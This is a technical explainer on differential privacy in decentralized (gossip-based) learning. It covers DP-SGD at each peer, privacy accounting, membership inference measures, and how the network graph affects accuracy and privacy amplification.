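# Differentially private training in decentralized learning: effects of DP-SGD on accuracy and membership inference

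## What are decentralized learning, differential privacy and membership inference?

In decentralized learning, several participants train one machine learning model together without pooling their data or using a central server. Each participant, such as a hospital or a phone, is a peer in a network. It trains a copy of the model on its own records, sends that copy's parameters to a few neighbours, and averages the copies it receives into its own. The records never leave the peer, but the parameters carry traces of them, and an attacker who reads the parameters can sometimes tell whether a particular record was in the training data. This attack is called membership inference. The standard defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change what an observer sees. Peers meet that limit by clipping their updates and adding random noise to them, using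 the DP-SGD algorithm. The noise makes the model less accurate, so the practical questions are how much accuracy is lost at a given level of protection and whether the layout of the network changes that loss.

### One round of training

Each of n peers holds a private dataset and its own copy of the model. Peer i's copy is a long list of numbers, θᵢ. A round has three steps.

1. Peer i draws a small batch of its records and computes the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest. It moves its parameters a short way in the opposite direction, to θᵢ − η gᵢ, where η is the learning rate.
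2. Peer i sends the result to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. Peer i replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models. This step is gossip averaging.

Stack the peers' models as the rows of one table θ(t), where t counts the rounds, and stack their gradients as the rows of g(t). The whole round then fits on one line:

θ(t+1) = W(θ(t) − η g(t))

Entry (i, j) of the gossip matrix W is the weight that peer i gives to peer j's model, and it is zero when i and j are different peers with no link between them. Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026) analyse this form of decentralized stochastic gradient descent in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD*. Some versions average first and then apply the gradient. In *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note that both orders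 converge in much the same way, although it is harder to prove that the average-first order generalizes well to new data. Other versions have no common clock, so each peer wakes up, averages and trains at its own times.

Centralized federated learning does the same job using a central server. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the server sends its current model to the participants, each participant trains it further on local data and uploads the result, and the server combines the uploads into a new global model. All participants therefore start the next round with the same model. In decentralized learning, each peer has its own model, and these models are only roughly the same.

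If every peer is linked to every other and all the weights are 1/n, one gossip step gives each peer exactly the plain average that a server would compute from the same updates. However, every peer also receives every other peer's model, whereas in the other set-up only the server does. With 50 peers, all-to-all exchange takes 2,450 model transfers per round, compared with 100 for a ring or for a server that receives 50 models and sends 50 back.

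### The gossip matrix and the spectral gap

Each row of W sums to 1 because its entries are the weights of an average. Most analyses also require each column to sum to 1, which makes W *doubly stochastic*. Gossip averaging then leaves the network-wide mean of the models unchanged, so no peer's data counts for more because of its position in the network. If every peer has k neighbours, W is doubly stochastic when each peer gives weight 1/(k+1) to itself and to each neighbour. If some peers have more neighbours than others, equal weights no longer make every column sum to 1. A common solution is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which gives the link between two peers a weight of 1/(1 + m), where m is the larger of their neighbour counts. Each peer gives the remaining weight to its own model.

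If W is symmetric, its eigenvalues determine how fast the models come to agree. The leading eigenvalue is 1 and corresponds to the state in which all peers agree, which averaging leaves unchanged. Each other eigenvalue is the factor by which one gossip step multiplies a particular pattern of disagreement between peers. The spectral gap is one minus the largest absolute value among these other eigenvalues. A large gap means fast mixing, in which each peer's contribution spreads through the network in few rounds.

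In a complete graph, where all peers are linked and all weights are 1/n, the other eigenvalues are all zero, so the gap is 1 and a single step produces full agreement. In a ring of 50 peers, where each peer gives weight 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours, the eigenvalues are (1 + 2cos(2πk/50))/3 for k = 0, 1, ..., 49. The largest one below 1 is about 0.9947, so the gap is about 0.005. The slowest pattern of disagreement, in which one side of the ring differs from the opposite side, takes about 130 rounds of averaging to shrink by half. After one round, a single peer's contribution is in three models, with a share of 1/3 in each. After two rounds it is in five models, with shares of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and it cannot reach the far side of the ring before round 25.

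Larger rings are much worse because the gap falls in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of peers, so doubling n cuts the gap to about a quarter. On a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join up), it falls only in proportion to 1/n. Takezawa and colleagues, who give these rates, square the eigenvalue before subtracting it from one, which roughly doubles the gap for a ring. Gaps from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers define the gap the same way.

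A small spectral gap does not always mean poor training. Takezawa and colleagues point out that, in many experiments, the graph has had little effect when peers hold similar data and a considerable effect when their data differ. Their analysis attributes this to the other eigenvalues, which the spectral gap does not capture.

### Graph families

A graph is *k-regular* if every peer has k neighbours, so the ring is 2-regular. In an *Erdős–Rényi graph*, each pair of peers is linked independently with the same probability p. For example, *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2025) draws connected graphs of 50 nodes with p between 0.1 and 0.4, which gives a peer between about 5 and 20 neighbours on average.

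*Expanders* are graphs with few links per peer whose spectral gap stays above a fixed positive value however large the network grows. Almost every large random k-regular graph with k of at least 3 is an expander. With five neighbours per peer and equal weights of 1/6, the gap of such a graph approaches about 0.17 as the network grows, while the gap of a ring approaches zero. Expanders are difficult to build when no participant knows the whole network.

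That difficulty is one reason why *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (Touat, Nicolas and colleagues, 2024) uses *dynamic graphs*, whose links change during training. In the protocol it adopts, a peer that wakes up swaps places with a random neighbour, so the peers move around while the graph keeps its shape. Each round t has its own gossip matrix W(t), and mixing over T rounds depends on the product W(T)···W(1). In the paper's simulations, the second-largest eigenvalue of this product fell much faster than in static graphs with the same number of neighbours. Intuitively, a peer on a static ring keeps averaging with the same two neighbours, whose models already resemble its own.

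### Membership inference

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a trained model and a record, and tries to determine whether the record was in the model's training data. The answer alone can be damaging. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that person's diagnosis.

The simplest attack uses the loss, which measures the model's error on a record. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a record with an unusually low loss is likely to be a member of the training set. The attacker picks a threshold and flags every record whose loss falls below it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the final loss is the strongest single predictor of membership, so this attack is a reasonable place to start.

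Here is an invented example with eight records. Four were in the training set, with losses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.90. Four were not, with losses of 0.20, 0.60, 1.10 and 1.50. The attacker could set the threshold in several places:

| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 75% |
| 0.40 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 75% |
| 1.00 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% |

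*Accuracy* is the share of the attacker's answers that are correct, and random guessing averages 50% when there are equal numbers of members and non-members. All three thresholds reach 75%, but their consequences for the people in the data differ. At a threshold of 0.15, everyone the attacker flags was in the training set, whereas at 1.00 a third of the people flagged were not.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags. Plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold rises gives the ROC curve, and the *attack AUC* is the area under it. The AUC also equals the chance that a random member has a lower loss than a random non-member. In the example, this is true for 13 of the 16 pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 0.81. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

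*TPR at 1% FPR* is the share of members the attacker finds while wrongly flagging at most 1% of non-members. Random guessing would find 1% of members. With only four non-members, this limit allows no false flags, and the attacker finds two of the four members, or 50%. A serious evaluation needs far more non-members.

The last measure matters most for individuals. Suppose an attacker identifies 2% of the members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The attack's accuracy is 50.5%, close to chance, but the people in that 2% have no protection. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) made this argument against average accuracy in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, and found that most earlier attacks did poorly at low false positive rates. Their attack, LiRA, accounts for some records being easy for any model to predict. The attacker trains "shadow" models with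 and without the record in question, then checks which group's outputs the target model's output resembles more.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) shows that overfitting is enough to make a model vulnerable to membership inference, but that a model can be vulnerable even if it performs as well on new data as on its training data.

The models that peers exchange also leak information about the training data. *Differential Privacy for Decentralized Learning* (Cyffers, 2024) presents an attack that lets one participant reconstruct another's data even when the two have no direct link. Keeping records local therefore doesn't protect them enough, so peers add noise.

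### Differential privacy

Let M be a randomized algorithm, and let S and S′ be two *neighbouring* datasets, meaning for now that they differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, swapping one record can make an outcome at most 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 8 it is almost 3,000. δ is a small probability added to this bound and is commonly set below one over the number of records. In decentralized learning, the output M(S) is what the attacker sees, which ranges from every message in the network (local DP) to only the messages that reach one particular peer (network DP).

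The definition limits how accurate membership inference can be. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, write this limit as TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, where TPR and FPR are the attack's true and false positive rates. At ε = 1 and a tiny δ, an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate identifies a given member at most 2.7% of the time. The limit holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and every other record in the dataset.

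Meeting such a guarantee requires knowing how much a single record can change the result of a computation. The *sensitivity* of a computation is the largest change in its result between any two neighbouring datasets. For example, replacing one number in a set of 100 numbers between 0 and 1 changes their average by at most 0.01, so the sensitivity of the average is 0.01. For a gradient, which has many coordinates, the change is measured by the length of the difference vector. The *Gaussian mechanism* adds normally distributed noise to the result, or to every coordinate if there are many, with a standard deviation proportional to the sensitivity.

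*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) expresses the Gaussian mechanism's privacy guarantee as a single number, μ. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling S from S′ by its output is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. For the Gaussian mechanism, μ is the sensitivity divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the averaging example, a standard deviation of 0.01 gives μ = 1, and 0.02 gives μ = 0.5.

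Each value of μ sets an upper limit on all three attack measures. In the table below, the ε values and the limits on TPR come from the figures of Kulynych and Honkela. The other limits follow from the definition and are Φ(μ/√2) for AUC and Φ(μ/2) for accuracy, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest AUC | Highest accuracy |
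|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.3% | 0.53 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4% | 0.64 | 60% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 2 | 10 | 37% | 0.92 | 84% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks may be much less successful. Dong and colleagues regard a μ of 0.5 or less as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as providing basically no privacy.

Most papers report ε, but μ is useful because a single (ε, δ) pair can describe DP-SGD very badly. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no attacker can exceed a TPR of 61% at an FPR of 10%, but someone who knew only the training run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ would have to allow for a TPR of 99.95%. It also shows that ε values at different δ are not comparable, since a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with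 ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. However, μ is not on the same scale as ε, and it can be a loose description when the noise is not Gaussian (*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, 2026).

### Many rounds, and whose data counts

Each round of training releases information, so the privacy loss accumulates. This is called *composition*. Under Gaussian DP, rounds with parameters μ₁, ..., μ_T together satisfy Gaussian DP with μ = √(μ₁² + ... + μ_T²), even when each round depends on the outputs of earlier rounds, as it does in training. A hundred rounds at 0.1 each give a total of 1. Ten thousand rounds at 0.1 give 10, which is almost no protection, and reducing that total to 1 would require ten times as much noise in every round. Later computation on a noised output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it goes back to the data. Once a peer has sent out a noised model, its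 neighbours can therefore average that model as often as they like without further reducing the sender's privacy.

These guarantees depend on what "neighbouring" means. Koskela and Kulkarni treat two datasets as neighbours if they differ in one record at one peer, as does *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues, 2025). The alternative is to let all of one user's data differ, which hides whether that user took part at all but is much harder to achieve. Dong and colleagues prove that a guarantee of μ for one record becomes kμ for a group of k records. A user who contributes 20 records under a one-record guarantee of μ = 0.1 therefore has only a guarantee of μ = 2 for all 20 together, and the ceiling on TPR at 1% FPR rises from 1.3% to 37%.

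## How does each peer apply DP-SGD?

Each peer runs DP-SGD on its own records, much as it would if it were training alone. The network plays no role until the peer sends out its model. In each round, peer i repeats the first six steps below τ times and then performs the last two once. J is the number of records the peer holds, and B is the intended batch size.

1. Draw a batch, letting each record in with probability q = B/J.
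2. Compute a separate gradient g(x) for every record x in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to length C: ḡ(x) = g(x) / max(1, ‖g(x)‖/C).
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise: s = Σ ḡ(x) + ξ, with ξ ~ N(0, σ²C²I), where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size: g̃ = s/B.
6. Update the model: θᵢ ← θᵢ − η g̃.
7. Send θᵢ to the neighbours.
8. Average: θᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ θⱼ.

*Topology-Aware Privacy Amplification in Decentralized Learning* (Tomassen, 2026) gives this loop, except that its peers draw exactly B records. The random batch size comes from *Generalizing Differentially Private Decentralized Deep Learning with Multi-Agent Consensus* (Bayrooti, Gao and Prorok, 2023). The choice between a fixed and a random batch size can change ε by a factor of ten.

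Suppose a model has two parameters, C is 1, and the batch holds two records with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), whose lengths are 5 and 0.5. Clipping shrinks the first to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged, so the sum is (0.9, 1.2). With σ = 1, each coordinate receives noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is about as large as each coordinate of the sum. A hundred records with similar gradients would make the sum about fifty times larger without adding any noise, so the noise distorts the sum most when batches are small.

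The peer has to clip each record's gradient before summing. If it clipped only the batch average, one extreme record could change that average by up to 2C instead of C/B, and the peer would have to add enough noise to hide the larger change. Per-record clipping rules out batch normalization, a common neural-network layer that mixes the examples in a batch. Bayrooti and colleagues replace it with group normalization, which normalizes each example separately.

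C does not affect the privacy guarantee, because the noise scales with C. A low C distorts the gradients, and a high C adds more noise. Bayrooti and colleagues use C = 1 for centralized training and C = 10 for their decentralized algorithms, which converge more slowly.

In a real network, the noise is much larger than the gradient. Touat and colleagues train a small image classifier with 124,000 parameters. At σ = 1, the noise vector for a model of this size is about 350C long, while the sum of 50 clipped gradients is at most 50C long. Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and largely cancels out, while the gradients keep pointing roughly the same way.

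### Why sending the model costs no extra budget

Under local DP, the adversary reads every message. It knows which models peer i averaged, so if peers take one local step per round, it can subtract that average from peer i's next message to get the noised gradient. The guarantee therefore has to hold for the noised gradient. Steps 6 to 8 are then post-processing, which uses no more of the privacy budget. Sending the model to twenty neighbours uses no more budget than sending it to one, since all twenty receive the same vector with the same noise. If the peer drew independent noise for each neighbour, the adversary could average the copies and remove most of the noise.

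Each new gradient uses the data again, so it adds to the total privacy loss. When a peer takes several local steps per round, the adversary sees only their combined effect. The usual accounting counts every step as if the peer had published it, so it may overstate the privacy loss.

A peer could also train without noise and add it once, to the outgoing model. In *Differentially Private Consensus-Based Distributed Optimization* (2019), each node perturbs its local state this way before sending it. For a single step, this can be equivalent to adding noise to the gradient. Zhu, Huang and colleagues point out in *PrivSGP-VR* that noise on the gradient is also noise on the model, scaled by the learning rate. The two approaches differ in two situations.

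If a peer adds noise only to the messages it sends and keeps a clean copy of its model, each later message contains the old gradients again under fresh noise. An observer who collects these messages can reduce the noise by averaging them. If the peer adds noise to the gradient instead, its own copy is noisy too, so there is no clean version to leak later.

The other is when the peer takes several local steps. One extra record changes the first update by at most ηC/B. After that, the peer computes every gradient at a slightly different point, and for a neural network there is no useful bound on how far those gradients move. Clipping guarantees only that each changes by at most 2C, so a later step could shift the model by 2ηC, 2B times as much as the first. The peer could clip its whole update instead, but the noise would then have to mask the entire update. That much noise may be reasonable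 for hiding everything a peer holds, but it is excessive for hiding a single record.

### Counting the budget

Take a peer that makes 100 steps on its full dataset with a noise multiplier of 10. For now, two datasets are neighbours if one has an extra record, so the sum in step 4 changes by at most C. The noise has standard deviation 10C, so μ is 0.1 per step and 1 in total. The conversion to (ε, δ) is

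δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

With μ = 1 and ε = 4.4, the first term is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the second about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is just under 10⁻⁵, so the run satisfies (4.4, 10⁻⁵)-differential privacy. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) proves that this calculation is exact for Gaussian noise, meaning that no smaller δ holds at the same ε.

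Because μ grows with the square root of the number of steps, this peer reaches μ = 0.5 after only 25 of its 100 steps. Stopping a little early would therefore lower its final μ only slightly.

Many experiments instead use Rényi DP, which bounds the privacy loss with one number for each order α above 1, and these numbers add up over steps. Touat and colleagues track their budget this way with Opacus, a software library for private training. Each of the same 100 steps contributes α/(2σ²), for a total of α/2. The standard conversion is ε = α/2 + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), which is smallest near α = 5.8 and gives ε = 5.3. A sharper formula gives about 4.7. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) compares both kinds of conversion and finds that even the sharper one overestimates ε. The same run can therefore appear with ε = 4.4 in one paper and 5.3 in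 another.

### Sampling, local steps and small datasets

Most peers train on batches, so a given record takes part in only some of the steps. If the adversary can't tell which steps those were, the loss is smaller. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem under which many small privacy losses combine into approximately Gaussian DP. For independent sampling at rate q over T steps, the approximation is

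μ ≈ q · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

The table below shows what it implies for a peer with a target of μ = 1. The last column gives the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient g̃.

| Local records | Batch size | Steps | Noise multiplier | Noise in g̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 2,000 | 2.3 | 0.047C |
| 1,000 | 50 | 8,000 | 4.5 | 0.091C |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 9.0 | 0.045C |
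| 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 4.5 | 0.023C |
| 100 | 50 | 2,000 | 22 | 0.45C |

When σ is well above 1, the last column is roughly C√T/(Jμ), which does not depend on the batch size. Taking four times as many steps doubles the noise, and having a tenth of the records multiplies it by ten. *DP-CSGP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) derives a noise variance of the same form, proportional to T/(J²ε²). It assumes that no gradient exceeds a fixed length, whereas DP-SGD enforces the limit by clipping. It also leaves a constant unspecified, so the formula shows how the noise scales but not how much to add.

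The dependence on J is the main difficulty for decentralized learning. Splitting 50,000 records among 50 peers leaves each with 1,000, and under local DP each peer must hide a record among only those 1,000. If a peer has fewer records than the intended batch size, it uses all of them at every step and gains no privacy from sampling.

Tomassen recommends large batches because they combine more gradients before the noise is added, which can improve accuracy at the same noise multiplier. This is true, but larger batches also weaken privacy if the noise multiplier and the number of steps stay the same. A peer with 1,000 records that increases its batch size from 50 to 200, while keeping σ = 2.3 and 2,000 steps, goes from μ = 1 to μ = 4. The benefit comes from taking fewer steps. With 500 steps, the peer makes the same number of passes over its data, and the table shows half the noise in each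 averaged gradient.

On two of their image datasets, Touat and colleagues run three local passes per round for 250 rounds, so each record enters 750 batches on average. At q = 0.1 that means 7,500 steps, and μ = 1 would require a noise multiplier of about 8.7. In the basic gossip protocol they study, a peer also trains every time a model arrives, so each peer has to count its own steps, because the number depends on how often its neighbours send models.

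All these figures assume that records enter the batch independently. In a batch of fixed size, adding one record means leaving out another, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C. *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues, 2024) shows that fixed-size sampling therefore needs twice the noise. At some realistic settings, ε is about 1 with independent sampling and above 10 with fixed-size batches. The paper also reports that many implementations shuffle the data and cut it into batches, but use an accountant that assumes a different sampling method, so the ε they compute may be far too low.

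### From private consensus to directed graphs

In the earliest work, *Differentially Private Iterative Synchronous Consensus* (Huang, Mitra and Dullerud, 2012), agents agree on a common value while hiding their starting values, which are numbers rather than training data. *Differentially Private Distributed Optimization* (2014) instead minimizes a sum of private functions. It adds Laplace noise to each message and reduces the noise each round because the algorithm's steps also shrink. It hides an agent's entire objective function, a stronger aim than hiding one record.

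In *Personalized and Private Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning* (2017), Bellet, Guerraoui and colleagues gave each participant its own model and removed the common clock. Their convergence proof covers only convex problems, which excludes neural networks. Abadi and colleagues had introduced DP-SGD for centralized deep learning in 2016, and decentralized versions soon followed. In *Decentralized Differentially Private Without-Replacement Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), Jin, He and Dai had peers work through their records without repeats, as ordinary training software does. *LEASGD* (2018) sorted peers into leaders with low loss and followers with high loss. *Private and Communication-Efficient Edge Learning* (2020) dropped that sorting as too complex to implement, and combined Gaussian noise with messages that carry only a random part of the update.

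*A(DP)²SGD* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2020) combines asynchronous training, neural networks and Rényi accounting. Each worker computes a gradient on the copy of the model it last read, adds noise, and applies the result to a model that may have changed in the meantime. The convergence proof requires a limit on how old that copy can be. If training runs long enough, the error shrinks at the same rate as without noise, 1/√T for T iterations, but with an extra term proportional to the noise variance. For a fixed privacy budget, that variance grows with T, so more training eventually stops helping.

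Bayrooti and colleagues generalized these separate designs into a method for any decentralized algorithm that uses gradients. They identify the term that uses private data, clip it, add noise to it, and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

### Push-sum averaging

The gossip matrices described so far need two-way links. If peer A can send to B but B can't reply, A can't balance the weights. Two-way exchange can also deadlock when peers wait for each other. PrivSGP-VR and DP-CSGP avoid both problems by using push-sum averaging, in which a peer needs to know only how many others it sends to.

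Each peer splits its model into equal shares, keeps one and sends out the others, so every column of W sums to 1. The total across the network stays the same, but the rows no longer sum to 1, and peers with many incoming links accumulate too much. Each peer also carries a number w, which starts at 1 and which it splits and sends in the same way. Dividing the model x by w corrects for the excess.

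Suppose A sends to B and C, B sends to C, and C sends to A. A, B and C start with the values 0, 3 and 6, which average 3.

| | x at A, B, C | w at A, B, C | x/w at A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 3, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 3, 6 |
| After one step | 3, 1.5, 4.5 | 0.83, 0.83, 1.33 | 3.6, 1.8, 3.4 |
| In the long run | 3, 2, 4 | 1, 0.67, 1.33 | 3, 3, 3 |

Each peer computes its gradient at x/w, adds the noise and applies the result to x. The number w depends only on the graph, so peers can send it without noise. In DP-CSGP, each peer also compresses its messages by sending an approximation of the difference between its model and the copy its neighbours already hold. The model already contains the noise, so compression uses no additional privacy budget.

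### Gradient tracking

When peers hold different kinds of data, their gradients disagree even at the best shared model, where they cancel only in the sum. Each peer's local step therefore pulls it away from that model. Gradient tracking gives each peer a running estimate yᵢ of the network-wide gradient, which it also exchanges with its neighbours:

yᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t) + g̃ᵢ(t+1) − g̃ᵢ(t)

θᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (θⱼ(t) − η yⱼ(t+1))

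If every y and g̃ starts at zero and W is doubly stochastic, the average of the y values always equals the average of the latest noised gradients. Each peer therefore updates its model using an approximation of that average instead of its own noised gradient.

In the private version of gradient tracking by Bayrooti and colleagues, each peer subtracts the noised gradient it stored at the previous step instead of querying the data again. Tracking therefore uses no more privacy budget than plain DP-SGD, but it doubles the size of every message.

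### What a published ε refers to

The worked example gave ε = 4.4 for datasets that differ by one extra record. If neighbouring datasets instead differ by one replaced record, a clipped gradient in the sum is replaced by another that may point the opposite way. The sum can then change by as much as 2C, so μ is 2 and ε is about 10 for the same run. Bayrooti and colleagues define neighbours by replacement, but they set their noise using the standard analysis of the sampled Gaussian mechanism, which assumes an added or removed record.

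Papers also differ in whether ε applies to one record or to all of a user's data, and converting between the two requires extra assumptions. To compare their accounting with an earlier user-level analysis, Bellet and colleagues (2025) had to assume that the attacked peer uses the same single record at every step.

The choice that is easiest to miss is whether the privacy budget applies to each peer or to the whole network. Xu and colleagues' noise formula multiplies the number of workers by the size of the smallest local dataset, as if every step sampled from one pooled dataset. This counts the random choice of which worker trains next as part of the sampling, but under local DP the adversary sees who sends each message, so that choice adds no privacy. With K workers, each active in about 1/K of the steps, a per-peer guarantee at the same ε needs roughly √K times as much noise, or four times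 as much with 16 workers. Zhu, Huang and colleagues re-derived the accuracy bound of A(DP)²SGD for a per-peer budget before comparing it with that of PrivSGP-VR, which also lets each peer choose its own ε and δ.

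## Whom does the noise protect against, and how much does the graph add?

The budgets calculated so far are for an adversary who reads every message in the network. But a peer receives messages only from its neighbours, and by the time a distant peer's gradient reaches it, other peers have mixed in their own noise. Counting that extra noise gives a smaller ε, or lets each peer add less noise for the same ε. Researchers call this effect *privacy amplification by decentralization*. Its size depends on the graph, the distance between the two peers and what the observer receives.

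### Four trust models

| Trust model | What the adversary sees | Whom the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Central DP | Only the final model, or only the averages that a trusted server releases | Anyone who uses the model |
| Local DP | Every message in the network | Anyone, including all the other peers acting together |
| Pairwise network DP | The messages that reach one given peer | That peer, acting alone |
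| SecLDP | Every message, but not the random secrets that pairs of neighbours share | An eavesdropper, or a curious peer who knows only its own secrets |

Decentralization could close the gap between central and local DP. Suppose 50 peers each hold a number that one record can change by at most 1, and each adds noise with standard deviation 1. Then μ is 1 against an adversary who sees a single peer's noised number. If the adversary sees only the average of all 50, one record changes it by at most 1/50 and the noise has standard deviation 1/√50, so μ is 0.14. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε falls from 4.4 to about 0.5. A trusted server could reach μ = 1 with a seventh of the noise. In general, with n peers and at the same privacy level, the squared error of a private average is n times larger under local DP than under central DP.

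*Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* (Cyffers and Bellet, 2020) introduced network DP, a privacy model between local and central DP. It requires that, for every two peers u and v, the messages v sends and receives satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with respect to u's data. The pairwise version gives each pair its own ε, so a peer can have a stronger guarantee against a distant peer than against a neighbour. Both versions assume that peers follow the protocol and that nobody intercepts their messages, so the peers need encrypted channels. If an adversary can read all the traffic, the setting reduces to the local model.

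SecLDP assumes that the adversary can read all traffic after neighbours have exchanged secrets, but doesn't know the secrets. In Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues (2024), *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning*, the secrets are random seeds, which each pair of neighbours exchanges in one encrypted round and later uses to generate the same random numbers. SecLDP lies between local DP, where the adversary knows every seed, and central DP, where it can't read the messages either. The seeds help only if the algorithm uses them, and the paper's algorithm, DECOR, uses them to generate noise that cancels between neighbours. Against a curious peer, SecLDP is a stronger guarantee than network DP because it holds even if that peer reads messages from the whole network.

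### Three peers in a line

Peers 1, 2 and 3 form a chain with peer 2 in the middle. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, peer 2 gives weight 1/3 to each of the three models. In every round, each peer adds a clipped gradient and fresh noise with standard deviation 1 to its model, sends the result, and averages it with the models it receives. The peers' first messages are s₁, s₂ and s₃, and one record at peer 1 can change s₁ by at most 1.

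Peer 2 receives s₁ with only peer 1's noise added, so μ = 1, as under local DP. Peer 3 receives s₂, which contains nothing from peer 1.

In the second round, peer 2 starts from (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3, adds a new gradient and new noise, and sends the result. Peer 3 already has s₂ and s₃, so it can subtract them, leaving s₁/3 plus peer 2's new gradient and noise. The record can change this sum by at most 1/3, and the noise has a standard deviation of √(1/9 + 1), or 1.05. This gives μ = 0.32 against peer 3. Later messages also contain part of the same gradient, and counting all of them raises μ to 0.39.

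The protection comes from peer 2's new noise. If the peers added noise only once and then averaged, peer 2's second message would be exactly (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3. Peer 3 could subtract s₂ and s₃ to recover s₁ in full, so the extra hop would give peer 1 no extra protection. Distance helps only when the mixture contains noise that the observer can't remove.

If a record pushes peer 1's gradient in the same direction every round, its traces add up. Against peer 2, μ² grows by 1/σ² per round. Against peer 3, it grows by about half as much, because the noise of two peers still hides the record after peer 3 subtracts its own. After 100 rounds with σ = 10, μ is 1 against peer 2 and about 0.71 against peer 3, which at δ = 10⁻⁵ correspond to an ε of 4.4 and about 3. These figures assume that the gradients are fixed in advance, which they are not in real training.

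### From a walking model to gossip

Cyffers and Bellet gave the first proofs of amplification for a single copy of the model, a *token*, that moves from peer to peer, rather than for gossip averaging. Each peer that receives the token adds a noised gradient and passes it on. On a complete graph where the next recipient is chosen at random, the token takes n steps on average to return to a peer, and by then it contains many other peers' contributions and noise.

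For computing sums, this lowers ε by a factor of order 1/√n compared with local DP, which matches a trusted server. For gradient descent the factor is of order (ln n)/√n, but the proof gives this factor only when the number of steps is roughly n², far more than most training runs use. The noise for shorter runs was calculated numerically. In a test with 2,000 users holding eight records each, training with that noise came close to centralized DP-SGD at ε = 1, while training with enough noise for local DP diverged.

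These results assume that a peer doesn't know who held the token before it or who holds it after the next hand-over. If peers do know this, some will by chance pass the token directly to the same observer many times, and the amplification again reaches full size only after about n² steps.

Cyffers, Even and colleagues (2022), in *Muffliato*, extended the idea to gossip on any graph. In their basic algorithm, each peer adds noise to its value once, and the peers then average for T rounds. For training, they repeat this after every gradient step. The paper bounds the loss from peer u to peer v by

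f(u, v) = (αΔ²/2σ²) · Σ_w Σ_t (Wᵗ)²ᵤw / Σₖ (Wᵗ)²ₖw

Here w runs over the neighbours of v, t over the rounds from 0 to T − 1, and α is the order of Rényi DP. The factor in front of the sum is the local loss from releasing u's noised value once, where Δ is the largest change in that value. Each term compares the weight of u's value in one message with the total noise in that message. The weight is small when u is far from w, so the bound falls with distance.

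Averaged over all peers u, the bound is the local loss multiplied by the number of messages v exchanges and divided by n. In an expander, each peer has few neighbours and the network needs few rounds to agree, so the trade-off between average privacy loss and error matches central DP up to constants and logarithmic factors. There is no gain over the local loss in a ring, because it needs too many rounds, or in a complete graph with synchronous rounds, because every peer receives messages from all the others.

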